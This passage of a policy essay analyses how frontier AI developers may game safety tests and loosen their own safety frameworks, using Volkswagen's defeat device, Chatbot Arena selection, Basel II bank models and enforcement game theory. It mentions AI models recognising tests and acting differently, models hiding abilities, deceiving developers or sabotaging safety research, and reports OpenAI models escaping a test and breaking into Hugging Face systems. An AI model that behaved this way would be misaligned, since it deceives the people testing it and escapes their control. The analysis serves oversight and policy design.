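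In an extreme version of the model, the agent has no preference between spending an hour on one task or the other. Any reward for the measured task then leads the agent to spend no time on the unmeasured one. If the result is worthless without the unmeasured task, it is best to offer no incentive, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay renovation contractors a bonus for finishing on time. The contractor would save time by taking less care over details, which the homeowner cannot measure. Clients in commercial construction, who can specify and check quality, commonly offer such bonuses.

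The argument for weak incentives depends on the agent doing some unmeasured work anyway. A developer that would do no general safety work has none for a demanding test to displace. Safety rules also rarely reward every extra point on a test. With a pass mark, a developer just below the line has a very strong reason to prepare for the test, while one far above it has almost none. A regulator could make the consequences of failing less severe by responding to a low score with a closer examination instead of automatically blocking release. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly give general safety its own staff and budget, which the people preparing for the test cannot use.

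### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The best-documented cases of test gaming come from car makers. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, which is quite unlike ordinary driving. Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected the test and turned on the full emissions controls only during it, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Volkswagen later admitted that three generations of its cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

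The tests that exposed this were meant to show that diesel cars could run cleanly. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hoped to prove it to European legislators with cars sold in the United States, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that did the work. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. They drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State and also tested two of the three in the Californian regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another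 by a factor of 5 to 20.

The road measurements alone did not get Volkswagen to admit to the software. The researchers delivered their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted to the software only on 3 September 2015, after the EPA and California had demanded an explanation. The affected models went back to 2009, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB. The road project was cheap, with an award of about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

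Regulators could also charge Volkswagen because the US Clean Air Act prohibits such software, which it calls a "defeat device". If the law had only set a limit for the laboratory, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars met it. An AI rule could likewise forbid developers from building a model or filter that behaves better when it detects a test. AI models may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without the developer intending it.

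Volkswagen was probably not the only carmaker to use defeat devices. A later ICCT report examined European diesels from before 2017, when Europe added road tests to its approval process. In about 1,400 controlled tests by government authorities, nitrogen oxide readings were suspiciously high in 85% of tests on cars built to the older Euro 5 standard and 77% of tests on early Euro 6 cars. The ICCT itself set the threshold for suspicion, so a high reading suggests a defeat device but doesn't prove the car had one.

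Fuel consumption ratings show how gaming can grow after a measure acquires legal force. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compares cars' laboratory ratings with the fuel used by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. Before 2007, when no European policy depended directly on the ratings, the gap between the two was small and fairly stable. It then rose sharply, averaging more than 50% for cars of the 2014 model year. About 65% of the apparent improvement since the policies began was false, according to the two economists' summary of an earlier version of the paper, published by the Cato Institute under the same title.

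Reynaert and Sallee found that gaming can leave buyers better off. A false rating misleads people into choosing the wrong car, and without a regulation it also lets the seller charge more for an improvement that doesn't exist. Under a strict regulation, however, gaming saves the manufacturer the cost of real compliance, and part of that saving reaches buyers through lower prices. In most of the simulations, the savings outweighed the harm from bad choices, often by a factor of about ten. Buyers benefited overall even when they fully believed the false ratings.

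This calculation leaves out the pollution that the regulation was meant to reduce. The two economists valued the missing emission cuts across Europe at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, using a price of $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Like the car buyers, AI customers could have little reason to complain if gaming a safety test gets them a cheaper model a few months earlier and most of the risk falls on strangers. Honest competitors may soon start gaming the tests too. In the simulations, regulation roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming when all the others were honest.

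### The best of many runs

If scores vary from run to run, a developer can game a test without changing its model by running the test several times and reporting only the best score. Suppose a model would refuse 90% of dangerous requests in the long run, but its score on any one test varies around 90 with a standard deviation of 4 points, because the questions differ and the model's answers are partly random. The best of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.163 standard deviations, or about 4.7 points, above the true value. The pass mark in the table is 95.

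| Number of runs | Average excess of the best score | Chance that the best score reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 43% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 67% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 89% |

Every score in this example is genuine. The developer misleads the regulator only by leaving out the others.

The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could enter many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released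 Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March of that year, and academic laboratories tested none.

To see how much luck could matter, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

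The site's operators rejected much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. By their calculation, picking the best of 50 private tests adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. They added that any provider may test private versions, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, they objected that the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of the simulated scores, and that this choice determined the result. A company that picks its highest scorer may have found a lucky version or a better one, and the operators consider finding the better one part of a leaderboard's job.

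The operators have a point about the simulation, and their distinction between luck and quality also applies to safety tests. A developer that builds five versions and releases the safest has done something useful. But the overlapping margins of error are a weak defence, since they measure the same random variation that a company exploits when it reports only its best score. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison was also disappointed that the operators' first public reply did not address the unpublished scores, from which the public could have learned how well each company builds its models. The rules in LMArena (2025) still allow several private versions, but a model's score is now marked as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release.

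A developer also gains less from selection when its versions are similar. If they tend to fail on the same questions, their scores rise and fall together, and chance produces smaller differences between them. When the scores have a correlation of ρ, the average gain in the example shrinks to 4.7 × √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in a family of models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Pooling all the questions gave 0.90, which would reduce the gain to 1.5 points. For the combined score, in which a small maths test counts as much as a much larger general one, the correlation was only 0.46, which leaves a gain of 3.4 points. An auditor who used the pooled figure would have underestimated the gain by more than half.

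Yang and Chen also calculate how many hidden attempts it would take for a claimed lead to stop being statistical evidence. They applied the method to a different public leaderboard, where 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to count as evidence even if no developer had picked the best of several versions. Outsiders can only guess how many versions a company tried, but a regulator can require the company to report the number.

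These studies concern capability scores, which developers use to advertise. It is unclear how often developers select among safety results in the same way, because the public seldom sees the runs they discard.

### Familiar questions and substitute models

Training for a known test can raise the score much more than luck can. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of the mixture was Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about a website where people keep asking new questions. That is a fair defence of the website, but many safety tests are also fixed sets of questions,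 and developers could train for them in the same way.

A developer can also submit a different model from the one it releases. Meta entered a Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta had customised this version to please human voters, and the operators said it should have made this clearer (their statement is reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the name did label the model as experimental. After the operators added the ordinary version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which relies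 on a user's post for that figure.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was in open conflict with the company when he spoke, but he had held a senior post there.

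The same substitution would be more serious in a safety test, and a developer could make it without lying about the score. It could submit a model with every filter on and then sell access with some of them off. It could also submit a cautious version, find that customers dislike the refusals, and loosen the model a month after release.

### When a low score is the good one

A developer wants its model to fail a test for dangerous capabilities. If the model cannot carry out a practice task that resembles part of a cyberattack or the making of a weapon, the developer can argue that the model is safe to release. Whether the model succeeds depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out the ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Testers can give the model better tools, fine-tune it on similar tasks, remove its refusal training or let it try more times.

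Suppose a model solves such a task in 5% of attempts. If the testers allow one attempt, the developer can truthfully report a success rate of 5%. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty attempts, the probability is about 92%. A developer can therefore get a favourable result by allowing few attempts, which also saves money.

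Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that a test of this kind supports a claim of safety only if the testers have considered all the relevant ways to cause harm, no dangerous model could fail the practice task, and the elicitation was thorough. For misuse by criminals, they think a developer may be able to justify the assumption that the elicitation was thorough by giving its testers more than the public will get, such as a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, they see no way at present to show that testers have found the limit of its abilities.

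The two researchers would require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the reasoning. Development would stop if the justification were inadequate. This rule is demanding because the researchers believe that developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions well, and a regulator that applied it strictly could halt most frontier work. Their paper explains how weak elicitation produces false reassurance, but it does not document a developer that deliberately held back effort. Limited time and skill would produce the same low score as holding back, so a regulator has to examine the effort as well as the result.

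### What better tests cost

Singh and colleagues propose making every submitted score on Chatbot Arena permanent and limiting each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. A safety regulator could apply the first idea to the official test by making developers register each attempt before they see the result. It should probably exempt informal tests, which developers run constantly to find faults, because they would run fewer if each one could later count against them. To correct for lucky scores, the regulator can test the chosen model once more on fresh questions. In the earlier example, the best of five runs averages 94.7, but the same model would average 90 on the new test. This requires only one additional test and still lets the developer choose its best version.

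Held-out tests, whose questions the developer has never seen, make it much harder to prepare a model just for the test. Experts have to write the questions, and few people have both the knowledge and the permission to write questions about biological weapons. The questions can also leak to the developer during testing. A company that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena can collect every request that users send to it. A regulator that tests a model on the developer's servers would reveal its questions in the same way, so it would need to write new questions for each test or run a copy of the model on its own machines. Secrecy also makes a failed test hard to appeal, because the developer cannot check whether the questions were fair. The regulator could let an independent expert review the questions, or publish old ones once it has replaced them.

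Developers update their models often, which makes it harder to test the released version. A full test after every small change would delay all updates, including security fixes. The regulator could instead keep a record of the tested model, its filters and its standing instructions, and require a new test when any of these changes substantially. Developers would then have a reason to call each change small, so the regulator would also need to test some of the updates they describe as minor.

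A rule on documenting elicitation would require developers to record the number of attempts, the tools and fine-tuning used, and the hours testers spent. An auditor could then repeat part of the work with more effort, and a much higher score would suggest that the original test was too weak. Testers need access to a less restricted model for this, which creates a security risk. Barnett and Thiergart would also withhold details that could give attackers ideas. A long record can still describe poor work, particularly if the developer decides how much effort is enough.

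The Volkswagen case is a strong argument for comparing test scores with results in use. An AI regulator could ask for a random sample of real conversations and count how often the model helps with the kinds of request it refused in the test. If a model refused 97% of dangerous requests in the test but only 85% in the sample, the regulator would need to investigate the gap, as with the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions. To measure it, someone would have to read private conversations or trust software to do so. The method works better for common failures than for rare ones. Testing three cars was enough to expose Volkswagen because a car pollutes on every journey, but even a very dangerous model might have millions of conversations before anyone used it in an attack.

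## Letting developers write their own safety rules

Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels rely on tests but also require safety frameworks. They have developers write these frameworks because developers know their models far better than legislators do, and because training methods change faster than legislatures can amend statutes.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation in a 2003 article. A regulator can also prescribe a technology, which works when firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, or a result, which works when the regulator can measure it easily. They argued that making firms do their own planning suits risks where firms differ and results are hard to measure. One of their examples was food safety, in which a plant has to work out where contamination could enter its own production line and monitor those points.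 Frontier AI clearly has the measurement problem, since nobody can count the disasters that a framework prevented. But the few companies at the frontier build fairly similar systems, so the case for letting each one write its own rules rests mostly on how fast the technology changes.

### The gain from promising less

Suppose a developer must publish a framework in January and expects to finish a new model in June, with a 50% chance that the model reaches a danger threshold. The developer could write a strict framework, promising to hold back a model that reaches the threshold until certain safeguards work. Holding it back would cost $50 million in delayed sales, but the strict framework would earn trust from customers and staff, which is worth $5 million to the developer. Or the developer could write a loose framework that promises "appropriate measures", which cost nothing extra. The regulator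 notices every broken promise and charges a fixed fine.

Backward induction starts with the developer's last decision, in June. If the developer has a strict framework and a dangerous model, it compares the fine with the $50 million it would lose by waiting. In January, it works out what each framework would cost on average, given what it would do in June. The figures are invented.

| Fine | Cheapest choice in June under a strict framework | Average payoff, strict | Average payoff, loose | Result |
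|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Break the promise, lose 0 | 5 | 0 | Strict framework, broken when it matters |
| 20 | Break the promise, lose 20 | −5 | 0 | Loose framework |
| 60 | Keep the promise, lose 50 | −20 | 0 | Loose framework |

A higher fine makes the developer keep a strict promise but also discourages it from writing one. In this example, no fine gets the developer to both write a strict framework and keep it. That would require the trust to be worth more than 25, half of the 50.

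If the developer can rewrite the framework in June, it has an even better option. It can publish the strict version in January, benefit from the trust, and switch to the loose version once it knows that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer pays no fine because it hasn't broken a promise.

### What the law asks of a framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft of the model, and risks from the company's internal use of it. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. Legislative analysts noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards.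 A developer that wrote "we consult outside assessors where we judge this useful" would probably meet the requirement on outside assessors.

No authority has to approve the document. Under the penalty section of California (2025), only the Attorney General can sue, either because a required document is missing or deficient or because the developer broke its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

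A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. It also does not require the developer to publish before the change takes effect, so the developer could apply a weaker rule for weeks before the public reads about it. No one has to approve the justification. New York requires more detailed frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen.

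The EU's Code of Practice sets a higher standard. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the risks from their models acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached, so they always have a further level to watch for. The law firm Kennedys says signatories also notify the AI Office of the framework and reassess it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The AI Office can therefore judge a framework's content against the state of the art, though developers still choose their own risk levels. That standard may weaken if the leading developers all relax their frameworks.

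The frameworks vary a good deal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty companies had promised to publish a framework since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. All twelve explained how they would update their policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

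### Banks that measured their own risk

The best evidence on self-written rules comes from banking. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the older standard rules, the capital required for a company loan did not depend on how risky the bank thought the company was. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital, which saved it money.

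*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines German loan records from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted their own models, and these banks held about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time over several years. During that period, a company could have a loan from one bank under the new rules and a loan from another bank still under the old ones. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only the first bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

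For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when they were used to set required capital. At the median estimate, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The loans under the banks' own models were no safer, and in each of the five years they defaulted more often than the banks had estimated, at rates of 2.1 to 3.0%. For loans still under the standard rules, the same 45 banks' estimates matched actual defaults in the first year and slightly exceeded them afterwards. The banks also charged more interest on the loans under their own models, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9% on those under the standard rules, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the loans under the banks' own models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

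The underestimates were largest where banks had the most to gain from them. Banks with little spare capital reported lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. The gap between capital requirements and losses was also wider under an advanced version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

The three economists do not allege fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, its estimate of that borrower's chance of default did not change significantly. But in 2010, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before. One possible reason is that banks had less incentive to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower when a supervisor could not check those impressions. If so, the estimates could get worse without anyone entering a false number.

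These supervisors had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. They approved every model in advance, required banks to have used it for at least three years, and could compare its estimates with actual defaults every year. Disasters caused by AI are too rare to allow a similar check. But banks also had a more constant temptation to lower their estimates, because a fixed formula turned every small reduction into a saving, whereas an AI developer gains most from a low estimate when its model is close to a threshold.

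### What developers have done with their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was long the best-known example of a strict framework. It committed the company to either put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article is from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their promises.

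People at Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping the pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The German banks had a similar incentive to report low risk, since high estimates cost them money. Dropping the pause made it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also removed the main consequence that was supposed to follow.

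Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed promises stayed in a policy that the law does not enforce. Anthropic had supported the bill, but based on the worked example, we would expect a company to divide its promises this way if it valued a strict framework but not the legal risk of having one.

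The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI says such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Stating this exception in advance is more candid than making a promise the company would abandon under pressure, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

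The first public dispute over a framework under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, and said it was activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project claimed that some of these safeguards were missing, namely those against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group argued that the release therefore violated both the framework and SB 53.

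OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and its internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

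The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and Nolan's follow-up article in July mentions no official finding. California's statute excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The statute contains no such excuse for breaking a framework, so if the case reached a court, an honest misreading might not protect OpenAI from that charge.

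In July 2026 two other OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. They reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*). OpenAI could hardly argue that these models lacked long-range autonomy, though their behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Midas Project's founder thought they had, but conceded that OpenAI might be able to disagree because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

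It is unclear which promises are binding. In a February article, Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under Californian law, but in a July article she called it a voluntary commitment. A developer could avoid this confusion by stating which document is its framework under SB 53, and the state could require it to.

Vague wording also helped Google. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". After an update in February 2026, one mode of its Gemini 3 model scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. xAI instead set a numerical limit. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week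 later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could see the problem at once, even though the limit did not prevent the release.

### Learning or convenience

A developer can have good reasons to loosen a framework. Anthropic introduced the first one in September 2023, when nobody had experience of running a company by such rules. Some early thresholds were bound to be in the wrong place, and some safeguards probably proved too burdensome for the little protection they gave. Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that the freedom SB 53 gives developers is arguably a strength. Karnofsky's account also supports the case for loosening, because a rule that pressures a company to misjudge its own models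 is a bad rule even if it was well intended.

Kaplan's reason is harder to describe as learning about safety. Competitors' behaviour affects how much a pause would hurt Anthropic, but a dangerous capability is no less dangerous because a rival has it too. Still, a pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on. Gallagher cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Their view deserves some weight because they stated it in advance.

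The timing of changes should help to separate the two explanations. A developer can learn that a rule is wrong at any time, but it gains most from weakening the rule when a model is about to cross a threshold or has just crossed it. Suppose a developer is in that position for three months of every year. If the timing were random, about a quarter of its weakening changes would fall in those months. The probability of at least six out of eight falling there would be about 0.4%, but the probability of at least two out of three would be 16%, so that result would prove very little. In December 2025, METR listed Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks as only at main version two or three, so there are few changes to count yet.

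Timing can also mislead, because a company may not study a clause closely until it is about to apply, and may only then discover a real mistake in it. OpenAI published its reading of the autonomy condition together with the model that the condition exempted. The timing looks convenient, but an honest drafting problem would have come to light at the same point.

The direction and content of rule changes also help show whether a company is learning or acting for convenience. A company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too weak and tighten them. It should be able to point to results that outsiders can check, and to explain what now guards against the danger that the old rule addressed. OpenAI has already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure that it was, which a company intent only on avoiding duties would not have done. The German study could go further because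 it compared banks that had more to gain with banks that had less. There are too few frontier developers for such a comparison, so a regulator will have to judge changes one at a time.

### Making promises harder to weaken

Setting minimum content for frameworks would remove the loose option from the worked example. The legislature could require each framework to name measurable thresholds, a specific response to each and the person responsible for that response, but let the developer choose the numbers. The EU Code already does part of this. Bank regulators have moved in the same direction. The later Basel III rules restrict banks' modelling choices and limit how far banks' own estimates can reduce the capital they must hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, also see advantages in simple rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of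 capital however safe the bank believes its loans are. The equivalent in AI would be a few safeguards that every covered developer must have, whatever its tests show. However, a fixed list would become outdated and could make developers keep safeguards that no longer help.

Requiring notice before a developer weakens its framework would deal with the rewrite in June. The developer could be required to publish the weaker version 60 days before using it, and the old version would still apply to any model already in training. Changes that tighten the framework could take effect immediately. The regulator would also need a fast way to correct real mistakes, or a badly drafted clause could delay a harmless model. Developers will promise less at the start if they know they can't easily weaken their frameworks later, so a notice period works best combined with rules on the minimum a framework must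 contain.

Outside review can help with both if the reviewer judges the framework itself as well as the developer's compliance with it. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document is easy to comply with. She points out that in the United States, a specialist non-profit board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, not the companies being audited.

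Legislatures could also borrow from contract law, where courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If the Preparedness Framework was as ambiguous as OpenAI said, such a rule would have required the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI would have had a reason to fix the wording before release. Some developers would write longer, more cautious documents in response, but they could no longer gain from leaving a promise unclear.

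## Setting penalties and inspection rates

The worked example of a safety framework assumed that the regulator notices every broken promise. Real regulators check only some developers some of the time and miss some violations, so a developer that skips safety work may never be fined. The economist Gary Becker based his 1968 theory of crime and punishment on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A fine deters a rational offender if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from the offence.

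Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping safety work that its framework promises, mainly because it can release its model earlier. The fine is $1.5 billion, and an inspection finds the skipped work half the time. If the regulator inspects every release, the expected penalty is $750 million. If it inspects one release in ten, the expected penalty is $75 million, which still exceeds the gain. Inspections cost money, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker therefore suggested combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching anyone, according to the summary in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002).

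Very high fines have drawbacks. A start-up with $200 million cannot pay $1.5 billion, so its effective fine is $200 million. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly find violations at 2% of compliant developers, a $1.5 billion fine costs a compliant developer an average of $30 million per inspection. In a paper on tax evasion, *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) point out that a harsher penalty calls for more cautious prosecution, because officials may punish an honest mistake. Caution takes time and makes some cases too hard to prove, so raising the fine can lower the chance of collecting it.

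### When the regulator chooses too

Becker's rule treats the chance of an inspection as a given, like the chance of rain, which does not depend on what people do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Police prefer to patrol where people speed and to save the effort where nobody does, so drivers deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting a patrol as a given.

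The same holds for a regulator that can choose which releases to inspect. In the table below, an inspection costs the regulator $2 million, and finding a violation is worth $40 million to it in harm prevented and credit earned. Each cell gives the developer's payoff and then the regulator's, in millions of dollars, relative to a release where the developer does the work and nobody inspects. The regulator's payoffs leave out the harm from violations that it would miss anyway.

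| | Regulator does not inspect | Regulator inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the safety work | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Developer skips it | 50, 0 | −700, 18 |

The −700 is the gain of 50 minus half of 1,500, and the 18 is half of 40, minus the cost of 2. As in the game about test preparation, whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

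Call the developer's gain b, the detection rate d, the fine F, the cost of an inspection c and the value of a detected violation v. If the regulator inspects with probability q, skipping the work brings the developer b − qdF on average. That equals the 0 it gets from doing the work when

q = b/(dF) = 50/(0.5 × 1,500) = 6.7%.

If the developer skips the work with probability p, an inspection brings the regulator pdv − c on average. That equals the 0 it gets from staying at home when

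p = c/(dv) = 2/(0.5 × 40) = 10%.

The fine appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. It doesn't affect the violation rate, which has to leave the regulator indifferent about whether to inspect, because the size of the fine makes no difference to a regulator that gains nothing from collecting it. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
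|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 10% |
| Fine doubled to 3,000 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Gain from skipping halved to 25 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Cost of an inspection halved to 1 | 6.7% | 5% |
| Value of a detected violation doubled to 80 | 6.7% | 5% |
| Detection rate doubled to 100% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Fine cut to 1 | 100% | 100% |

Tsebelis proved two theorems about the fine. In equilibrium, a higher penalty leaves the frequency of violations unchanged and reduces the frequency of enforcement. He does not deny that a higher fine works at first. Developers become more careful, inspectors find nothing, and the regulator inspects less often. Developers then notice and return to their old rate of violations, while inspections settle at half their previous rate. Making compliance cheaper has the same effect. If a government paid for part of the safety work and so halved what developers gain by skipping it, the regulator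 would respond by inspecting half as often.

Tsebelis shows that the two sides can reach the same rates without calculating them, if each switches to whatever worked better last time. How long this takes matters a great deal for AI, because an agency that sets its inspection plan once a year could take several years to cut inspections after the legislature raises a fine, and the technology may be quite different by then.

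A follow-up article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990), concludes that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. For an AI regulator, that would mean making inspections cheaper or making detected violations matter more to the agency. Spending on tests that find hidden faults more reliably can also help, because a higher detection rate lowers both the violation rate and the inspection rate in the table.

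### What current fines can deter

In the last row of the table, the developer pays at most $1 million if an inspector catches it. Even if the regulator inspects every release, the expected penalty is only $0.5 million, so the developer still gains $49.5 million on average by skipping the work. No inspection rate deters the developer, but the regulator keeps inspecting because detections are worth more to it than they cost.

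New York's RAISE Act matches California's maximum of $1 million for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, which would also have been too little in this example. The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table uses the same $50 million gain and 50% detection rate.

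| Law | Maximum fine | Inspection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | No rate is enough |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | No rate is enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | No rate is enough |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 33% |
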